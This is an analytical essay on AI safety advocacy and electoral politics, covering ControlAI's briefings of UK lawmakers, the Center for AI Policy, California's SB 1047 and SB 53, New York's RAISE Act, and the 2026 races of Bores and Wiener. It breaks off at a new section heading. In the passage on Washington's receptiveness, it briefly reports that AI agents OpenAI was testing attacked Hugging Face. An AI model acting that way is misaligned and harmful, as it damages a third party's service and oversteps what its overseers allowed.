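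ControlAI usually asks lawmakers to publicly sign a short statement. Signatories note that leading experts want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, warn that superintelligent AI would compromise security, and call on the UK to introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had agreed to support the statement. The first ten were the hardest to persuade because they had to take a position no colleague had taken. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing her to other lawmakers. By February 2026, she had given 140 introductory briefings and the statement had more than 100 supporters.

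She had no contacts in Parliament when she started. She wrote to strangers and followed up repeatedly when they didn't answer. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. A colleague also taught her to accept an MP's offer to fetch coffee, even if the queue is long and the meeting short, because a visitor who rushes through her talking points seems to want only a signature.

ControlAI's supporters have compared its results with those of eight other British campaigns. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that ControlAI had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, after 16 months of work by about three full-time advisers. That is about 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. The writers disclosed a conflict of interest, since they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

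lgonza and the co-author found that about 48.5 per cent of people signed after a briefing, leaving out those who signed without one. Dividing all 125 signatures by the 160 or so meetings would give a misleadingly high rate of nearly four in five. The 48.5 per cent figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more sympathetic than the rest.

Signing may also be less politically risky for a legislator than the word "extinction" suggests. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is partly asking the government to keep that promise. ControlAI now argues for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the statement doesn't mention one, so some of the 125 signatories might vote against a prohibition.

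### Whether to mention extinction

When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but she kept the word because leading experts described the risk that way. She opens by handing the parliamentarian the list of scientists and chief executives who signed CAIS's one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, rather than by describing frightening scenarios. Once the parliamentarian has read the names, she explains why the signatories are worried.

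Orpheus helped draft that sentence and thinks it did perhaps 100 times as much good as many of his other projects. But in his own meetings, he usually listed loss of control over AI among other dangers and rarely emphasised it. He would emphasise it more if he held the meetings again. He also thought that the people already working on AI policy in Washington discouraged newcomers from saying what they believed.

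In 2025, Soares made a much stronger version of this complaint in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, accusing many people who understand the danger, especially in Washington, of cowardice. He recalls a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that might begin within three years.

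Soares also cited the response to the book he had written with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Still, his private meetings in Washington had convinced him that the message was getting through, and he was more hopeful than he had been in 2022.

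Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, disagreed about its lesson. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if the drafters had weakened it further. Soares thought politicians had seen modest reporting rules and reasonably concluded that the bill was about an ordinary industry. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views.

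A critic in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill. The critic argued that such a bill would have been easier to attack, and that the companies that lobbied against the actual bill were unlikely to have preferred it. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the wider debate, though he said this might be hindsight.

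The advice also depends on what the speaker believes. Another participant, who put the risk nearer to 25 per cent, thought some ways of stopping AI would make the world much worse. So they could not honestly tell an official that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, unless they also said what kind of stop they meant. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it.

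The critic also thought that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Events since then fit this explanation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, and Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The attack probably got senators' attention without help from advocates, though advocates may have helped them interpret it.

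Sneha Revanur has relied more on familiar harms. She founded the advocacy group Encode at 15 and has worked on AI bills in California and New York. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026, she described allies including socially conservative family groups, mothers whose children had died after using addictive AI companions, and performers who feared voice cloning. Such people, whom a statement about extinction might never have reached, can oppose a federal ban on state AI laws without sharing her concern about superintelligence. But some of them might be satisfied by a law that protects children from chatbots and does nothing about catastrophe. Revanur says Encode has clear internal limits on what it will give up to keep allies.

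Soares mainly objects to advocates who hide what worries them, but a coalition-builder like Revanur can be open about her own motives while working with people who have others. Candor and winning support are harder to reconcile in the text of a bill. Soares wanted the bill to name the threat even if that made it less likely to pass, while his friend wanted it to pass.

### The Center for AI Policy

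The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which Thomas Larsen announced in August 2023, explicitly gave extinction as its reason for lobbying. It wanted a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license advanced systems, and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless (Larsen, 2023, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*). Larsen wrote that CAIP would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, unlike organisations that develop ideas and build up influence for later use.

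Larsen ran the group at first, with Green-Lowe, a lawyer, as legislative director and Jakub Kraus in charge of operations. Lightspeed Grants and some private donors provided its first funding. CAIP later grew to about ten staff, and Green-Lowe took over as executive director.

In two years, staff at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff. They also organised eight briefings for over 150 staffers, and a day of demonstrations where researchers showed dangerous uses of AI to officials and Representative Bill Foster. Although CAIP spoke frankly about extinction, its briefings covered familiar subjects such as education, jobs and cybersecurity. By 2025 it had added smaller proposals to its licensing plan, including protection for whistleblowers.

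After CAIP closed, a former employee published an account of its achievements. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. Among other things, the edits gave one safety office more powers and made safety officials financially independent. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, though this may reflect how few groups were interested as much as CAIP's standing.

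That is one accepted set of edits for about every 135 meetings. The figure is a poor measure of the meetings' value, because many were meant to build relationships that might matter later. The former employee concluded that nobody really knew how much CAIP had achieved.

CAIP ran out of money in spring 2025. Green-Lowe wrote in *Please Donate to CAIP* that traditional donors had refused to fund further operations, and that the group would close unless it found more funding within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make later advocates' work harder. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy*, CAIP stopped most of its work that May.

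In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe blamed funders who preferred research. The former employee agreed in part but was harder on CAIP, saying it had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, which contributed to the early departure of two members of the founding team. The employee at first thought funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders.

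Some funders worried that a weak group would use up staffers' limited patience for AI safety, or that clumsy lobbying would turn AI into a partisan issue. The employee thought the second worry was reasonable, but pointed out that CAIP had built relationships with offices of both parties and that nobody consulted had called it harmful overall. An outside collaborator with no financial stake in the group considered it one of the best of its kind in Washington. A congressional staffer responded to one of its demonstrations by saying "that's terrifying".

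The former employee guessed that direct advocacy receives about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based mostly on public grants. A researcher thinking of joining an advocacy group therefore has reason to ask how long its money will last. CAIP's failure is weak evidence about how Congress responds to frank talk of extinction, because donors ended the experiment.

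### Technical people who changed careers

Larsen was a technical AI safety researcher before he ran CAIP, according to a job notice from the Center for AI Policy (2023). By the time the group closed, he had returned to research, but on forecasting the development of AI rather than alignment, at the AI Futures Project. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. One of its endings is human extinction.

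According to MIRI, Vice President J.D. Vance read the scenario. An interviewer later asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, and he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Few lobbyists or research reports get a vice president to think about that question, so this is weak evidence that Larsen had more influence as a writer. His time at CAIP may also have taught him what officials would read.

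Others have stayed. García Martínez disagrees with technical researchers who say their training makes them unsuited to talking to lawmakers. She says several of her ControlAI colleagues have technical research experience and brief lawmakers well. But they chose this work and kept doing it, so they are probably better at it than the average researcher would be. She also thinks advocates do more than repeat other people's research, because lawmakers' questions have exposed policy problems that took her team months to think through. She doesn't think reading prepares anyone for the meetings themselves, just as studying tennis keenly hasn't stopped her from missing half her serves.

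A researcher can also enter government as a technical expert, without having run a campaign first. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. But such a post depends on who wins elections. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies compete.

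Revanur's early experience with Encode was disappointing in a different way. It began as a network of unpaid students whose enthusiasm was hard to turn into results, so she reorganised it around groups that already had something at stake in AI policy. Later, after Encode filed a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers while he was at dinner with his wife. The story brought Encode more attention than it had ever had, but Revanur had to decide how forcefully to respond to a company with which she would be negotiating for years.

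She calls advocacy "literally the coolest job in the world" for the right person. She also warns that politics rewards persuasion while AI safety rewards meticulous analysis, and that getting good at one tends to make people worse at the other. An advocate can master a message without ever asking herself whether she believes it. This resembles the worry about honesty that a commenter raised in 2022, but it carries more weight coming from someone who does the work and recommends it.

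### After a friendly meeting

Orpheus and García Martínez both warn that politicians and their staff are too polite to tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. They therefore look for actions that require some effort or risk from the other person, such as introducing them to a colleague, sending them a draft for comment or signing something publicly. The table shows the firmest results each account reports.

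| Account | Contacts | Main request | Firmest result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus and hath | 50–70 meetings with congressional staff | Feedback on a licensing plan | About four strong allies |
| García Martínez | 140 introductory briefings | A public signature | More than 100 supporters, some of whom had no briefing |
| CAIP's former employee | More than 406 meetings with congressional staff | A licensing law and several smaller measures | Edits to three draft bills |
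| MIRI | Private dinners and meetings, with no total given | Praise for a book | Strong endorsements from five of about seven national security professionals |
| Qureshi, interviewing Revanur | No total given | State laws and no federal ban on them | Laws in California and New York |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One debate with two Dutch MPs | Attention to AI risk | Requests for a further meeting |

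The requests differ so much that the rows can't be ranked. Changing a clause in a bill may be worth more than dozens of signatures, or nothing if the bill doesn't pass. Revanur's laws are the most substantial result in the table, but many other people worked on them.

All of these writers and speakers also had reasons to publish. CAIP needed money, Soares had a book to sell, and García Martínez asks her readers to contact their own lawmakers. People whose early meetings went badly are less likely to write about them, and people who still work in Congress can rarely describe their office's business in public. None of the accounts compares offices that had a briefing with similar offices that did not, a comparison political scientists have made in randomised trials.

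In the period that lgonza and the co-author studied, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is imperfect because ControlAI concentrates on legislators outside the government, but it gives an idea of how many competing arguments ministers hear.

In the United States, Ted Lieu's record shows how little a legislator's sympathy can lead to. Lieu, a Democratic member of the House with a computer science degree, said in 2023 that advanced AI had "freaked out" even him, and he was the only sitting legislator to sign CAIS's statement on extinction. By 2024 he was helping to lead a House task force on AI. He told Politico (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*) that being scared was not enough to justify legislation, and that he would need to know exactly what harm a law was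 meant to stop. The task force's Republican leader, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He said more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced AI was really so dangerous.

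## What elections and bills show

In 2022, people in effective altruism and AI safety tried to get Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had never held office, elected to Congress. Flynn had studied AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and technology policy at Georgetown University. He ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th district and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics.

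Few first-time candidates have had so much money behind them. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The House Democrats' main super PAC added about $1 million. One appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum was for $5,800 from each reader, then the legal maximum for a primary and general election combined. Some supporters also travelled to Oregon to knock on doors.

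Andrea Salinas won with about 37 per cent of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18 per cent. He got roughly 13,000 votes, so the two super PACs spent more than $800 per vote he received.

The money may have hurt Flynn. Several rivals jointly condemned the House Democrats' super PAC for taking sides in a primary, and reporters asked why a billionaire in the Bahamas was interested in the Salem-area seat. Flynn was also little known in the district and had rarely voted in Oregon, while Salinas was a state legislator who had worked for three members of Congress. Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light only that November, so it doesn't explain the result.

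Flynn's defeat fits the advice to get political experience, since Salinas had a great deal and he had almost none. But her advantage came from years of working with people who later endorsed her, and a researcher couldn't get that from a few months of volunteering.

### Whether to seek office at all

Most of the discussion afterwards was about how to win next time. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the movement should instead try to influence people already in office.

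Flynn's supporters had reasoned that even a chance below 1 per cent of getting Congress to fund President Biden's $65 billion pandemic plan would justify the effort. The writer thought they had barely looked at how Congress works. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87 per cent chance of winning the House that November, and they won it, so Flynn would have spent his first term in the minority. The Democrats already held the House and still hadn't funded the plan. The writer suspected that the obstacle was the Senate filibuster, which House members can do nothing about. In the most recent complete Congress, only 14 of 101 new representatives had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The Tea Party and the left-wing "Squad" had each got a group of members elected without achieving their central goals.

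The writer also worried that winning would harm the movement. Members of Congress vote on everything, and American parties are coalitions. Almost all effective altruists lived in districts where only a Democrat could win, and only about 3 per cent identified as right-wing, so their politicians would become a faction of the Democratic Party. That would give opponents a reason to attack the movement and Republicans less reason to work with it. The writer preferred issues on which the parties had no fixed positions, because few people would bother to resist.

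The writer argued against a movement running and funding many candidates, but did not object to individuals running for office or working on campaigns. The writer was also surprised that nobody had suggested joining congressional staffs. A reader pointed out that the case for seeking office might be much stronger in other countries.

The argument about first-term members is sound, but it is based only on a member's first two years. House members usually win re-election, and someone who took office in January 2023 could have had four years' seniority by the start of 2027. The argument about opposition is weaker now. It depended on nobody having much reason to fight the movement on its main issues, and AI companies' executives and investors now spend tens of millions of dollars doing so. Still, advocates in California and New York gave the writer's alternative a serious trial by working through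 legislators who already held office.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. By then he had practised law for 15 years, served as a San Francisco supervisor and spent seven years as a state senator, according to CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run* (2025). The bill had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help to draft a bill and lobby for it. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine learning researcher. The others were Encode and an economic policy group. So people from the AI safety field supplied much of the policy expertise, and Wiener supplied most of the political expertise.

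The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. In August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener removed a proposed regulatory agency and criminal penalties for lying to the government. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened.

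Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Both chambers passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

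Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, and he rewrote it in July to follow these recommendations. Encode and the economic policy group sponsored this bill too, along with a newer organisation, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

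Passing SB 53 meant giving up most of what had made SB 1047 controversial. SB 53 has no general duty of care and no shutdown requirement, and legislators removed a provision for outside audits before the final vote.

Wiener's experience can't explain why SB 1047 failed in 2024 and SB 53 became law in 2025, because he was a veteran legislator both times. The advocates had learned more in between. Nathan Calvin, for example, worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and on SB 53 for Encode. But SB 53 required so much less that it might have become law even if everyone behind it had been new. National politics had also changed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (ynet, 2026) describes that fight as the turning point that roused the industry's opponents.

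Wiener showed the most political skill in using the governor's own experts. Newsom could hardly call a bill ill-informed when it followed advice he had commissioned. That advice existed because SB 1047 had reached his desk, so the failed bill probably helped the later one. The later bill was largely a success for people who think developers need only be open about their safety work, but it gave very little to those who think the law must prevent dangerous releases.

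### The RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025. Bores is closer than Wiener to the sort of person the advice is meant for. He has a graduate degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*, and worked at the data company Palantir before joining the Assembly in 2023, but he had not been an AI safety researcher.

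The legislature passed the bill that June, over opposition from technology trade groups and investors. It required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But a New York governor can negotiate changes for months after a bill passes, then sign it on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's SB 53. She signed in December, and the agreed version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines by 90%. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's and secured an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

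| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety plan; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Developers with full duties | Those that train models costing over $100 million | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those that spend over $100 million on training | Those with revenue above $500 million |
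| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two laws are so alike because Hochul could copy California's, which companies had already accepted. This supports a modest version of the claim that wins lead to more wins, but copying also limited what New York got.

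Nobody can compare the money on each side of any of these fights, because a company's lobbying reports list its total spending for a period and the bills it worked on, but not how much it spent on each bill.

### Alex Bores in New York

In October 2025, Bores and Wiener announced runs for Congress within two days of each other. Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, published an appeal for donations to Bores on the Monday. On the Wednesday he published one for Wiener, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (Neyman, 2025), which he wrote in less than 24 hours.

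Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins the seat. In November, Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation to override state laws, announced it would oppose him. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. At the time, Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed the RAISE Act.

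Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* explains that Leading the Future was copying the cryptocurrency industry's tactics. In 2024 a crypto super PAC spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and his defeat served as a warning to other politicians not to oppose the industry. The advertisements against Bores attacked his work for Palantir more than his views on AI.

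Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with about 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second with 34 or 35 per cent. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI safety rules had spent more than $19 million for him. Over $13 million of that came from a super PAC in the Public First network, which Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found to counter Leading the Future. A crypto executive's group spent another $3.3 million. DREAM NYC, supported by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety, spent $2.5 million.

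Outside spending was roughly $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher, including at least $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put behind Lasher. The figures above leave out Bloomberg's money, which makes it look as if Bores lost despite having more than twice as much outside money.

Lasher also had far better connections. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and as Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. Bores had been in the Assembly longer, but Lasher had spent more of his career in politics.

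It is hard to tell whether the attack on Bores worked. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance and Lasher 61 per cent. The day before the vote, they gave Bores 31 per cent and Lasher 68. Polls had Bores nine points behind in April. In May they had him within four points and sometimes ahead. He gained ground while Leading the Future was spending against him, and the attacks brought him friendly national coverage. But he might have gained more without the attacks, and the $19 million may have contributed to his gains.

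Voters also weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation. Lasher backed a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he said he wouldn't take his cues from the AI companies on either side.

### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener led the June primary with 41.3 per cent when about half the votes had been counted. Connie Chan, a city supervisor, had 28.6 per cent (SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026)). Saikat Chakrabarti, a former tech worker and Democratic operative, came third after spending nearly $10 million of his own money. California sends the top two candidates to the general election whatever their party, so Wiener faced another Democrat in November.

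Wiener beat Chan for the seat Pelosi was giving up after nearly 40 years, even though Pelosi had endorsed Chan in May. He led by 55 per cent to 44 with about 57 per cent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, and Chan conceded the day after the election.

Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*), but he probably didn't need the money. Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi’s seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026) describes him as a prolific lawmaker who had wanted the seat for years and had a strong base in the city, especially among LGBTQ voters. Leading the Future had not opposed him by the primary, when Bores was still its only target.

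Wiener's win is also a poor test of whether AI safety appeals to voters. His victory statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), mentions AI in part of one clause of a long list that begins with housing, health care and clean energy. He had built a career on other subjects before he became the field's best-known legislative ally, and those subjects still account for most of his support.

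The winners of these three races, Salinas, Lasher and Wiener, had all spent longer in politics, or at least in senior jobs, than the people they beat. But their experience came with endorsements, donors and a reputation among local voters, so three races can't show whether skill alone would have been enough.

### What people in the field gave

Researchers and engineers took part mostly as donors. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 directly to federal campaigns, and OpenAI's employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's count of official records. Anthropic's employees favoured candidates including Bores and Wiener. Anthropic's donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, which implies about 70 donors. These donations are sizeable, but tiny compared with the super PACs' budgets.

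A dollar given directly to a candidate is worth more than a dollar given to a super PAC. The candidate decides how to use it and can hire staff with it, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs. Federal law also entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a station's lowest advertising rate in the weeks before an election. Employees of AI companies gave Bores more than $450,000 directly. One person could give him at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined, so that total would take at least 65 people.

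The number of volunteers is unclear. A supporter commenting on Transformer's report of Bores's primary defeat thanked the organisers, the donors and the "friendbanking" volunteers, who ask people they already know to vote. Such volunteers get some of the recommended practice, but a single primary, which Bores lost by about four points, is little evidence of how many votes they won.

The race also had an effect inside OpenAI, where Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after heavy pushback from staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's workers had already sided with Anthropic's politics over their own leaders' in their donations. If the staff's objections changed Brockman's mind, they kept more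 money out of the election than all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees had given by March. Objecting took no political experience, but few researchers outside the leading companies could do the same.

One researcher appeared in the campaign in person. A candidate's advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

### Super PACs in the wider midterms

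Estimates of what each side spent vary a good deal:

| Source | Groups that favour stricter rules | Industry side | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Over $63 million (Public First's own figure) | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) | About $117 million |
| ynet, from a Politico investigation | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | $72.3 million |
| Stan, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch | Not given separately | Not given separately | $79 million in 68 races |

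The last row comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The counts probably differ because they include different groups and different kinds of spending. The industry did not heavily outspend its opponents by any of these counts, although Leading the Future had started more than a year before the election with about $100 million and no comparable rival.

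Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. News stories often call Public First Anthropic's super PAC, which is misleading because Anthropic barred its first $20 million from being used to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes a similar condition on its later giving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own. The restricted gifts may still have helped the super PACs indirectly, by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. In Transformer's view, the mistaken impression also helped Public First by making the network look like a match for Leading the Future.

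Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, on the Bores primary. They became much more cautious after June, and by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers attributed this caution to AI's growing unpopularity.

On election day, 3 November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First won with 10 of 17. These rates mostly reflect the races each side chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee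 that favours regulation, won all six of its races, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Those six wins are weak evidence that its money mattered, because it was a very good year for Democrats.

Donations also did not reliably get politicians to agree with donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. The same could happen to groups that favour regulation. An advocate who knows a politician well can sometimes tell in advance whether the politician's support is real, and this is a better argument for political experience than any of the win rates.

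### How much AI had to do with it

The day after the election, Democrats were winning almost everywhere and seemed likely to end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, according to Hashim (2026) in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Hashim didn't think AI had decided the outcome. A Republican consultant told McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, that voters were mainly concerned about the Iran war and its effects at home, though he thought his party's ties to the tech industry hadn't helped.

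Polls gave very different impressions of how much voters cared about AI. In one, fewer than 0.5 per cent of people named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. In another, reported in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), only 3 per cent picked AI as the country's most important problem. Yet Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These results are compatible, because someone can care about electricity bills, jobs and a nearby data centre and still name the cost of living when asked for a single issue.

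Voters' interest in AI was mostly not about misaligned superintelligence. Democrats who won in Ohio and Pennsylvania, including Sherrod Brown, campaigned against data centres. Brown's defeat two years earlier had been the model for the attack on Bores.

Manny Rutinel's victory is a better sign for AI safety advocates. He worked on Colorado's AI law as a state legislator and made his support for AI regulation central to his campaign in the state's 8th district (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Unlike Bores's and Wiener's seats, this was a swing seat, so a record on AI regulation at least didn't stop him from winning. But he too ran as a Democrat in 2026, and Colorado's law mainly addresses discrimination by automated systems rather than extinction risk.

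Bores drew a bolder lesson from the results, calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". He had an obvious reason to think so. His own primary suggests only that a candidate can survive opposing the industry, not that doing so wins elections.

The results may matter more for legislation than as a test of anyone's message. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger AI safety law in early 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With 56 senators, the Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, and Trump would have to sign the bill. A spokesman for Leading the Future also pointed to the 60-vote threshold and advised anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition. Opponents have the easier job, since they need to stop a bill at only one stage. People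 who can win over the last few senators should be unusually valuable in 2027, and very few AI researchers can do that.

The election has made the 2022 warning about parties more relevant. Public First backs candidates from both parties, but in close races, most of the Republicans supported by either side's super PACs lost. The new members with the strongest records on AI regulation are Democrats. If AI safety starts to look like a Democratic cause, that will help in the next two years but could hurt whenever Republicans return to power.

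### The cases side by side

Of the people discussed below, only Flynn went from research to running for office, and he lost. The other cases show what career politicians can do with ideas and money from the field, but not what a researcher would achieve by joining them. The well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because bills that die in committee rarely make the news and super PACs pick races for their own reasons.

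| Case | Political experience | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn, Oregon, 2022 | A researcher new to politics, against a state legislator and former congressional aide | Over $11 million in super PAC support for Flynn | Lost, about 18% to 37% |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | A veteran legislator, with advocates fairly new to lobbying | Lobbying on both sides; no usable total | Passed, then vetoed |
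| SB 53, California, 2025 | The same legislator and some of the same advocates | Lobbying on both sides; no usable total | Signed, with much weaker duties |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | A computer scientist in his second Assembly term and a state senator | Lobbying on both sides; no usable total | Signed after the governor had most of it rewritten |
| Bores, New York, 2026 | A state legislator, against a legislator with longer service as a senior aide | Over $19 million for Bores; over $8 million against him and at least $10 million for Lasher | Lost by four or five points |
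| Wiener, San Francisco, 2026 | About 15 years in elected office, against a supervisor and former aide | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting Wiener; a third candidate spent nearly $10 million of his own | Won, 55% to 44% in a partial count |
| Public First's candidates, 2026 | Mixed, including several sitting members and state legislators | Over $63 million by its own count | 10 of 17 won |
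| Leading the Future's candidates, 2026 | Mixed, many of them in safe seats | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 won, with two races undecided |

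## What experiments and statistical studies show

The record of elections and bills can't be used to separate the effect of political experience from the effects of the endorsements, money and luck that come with it. Social scientists can do this for parts of the question, for example by choosing at random which legislators hear from researchers, or by following the same lobbyist before and after she loses a contact. None of their studies covers AI safety researchers who went into politics, and most of the experiments concern issues on which no industry spends heavily to influence policy.

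### Whether contact with researchers changes what legislators do

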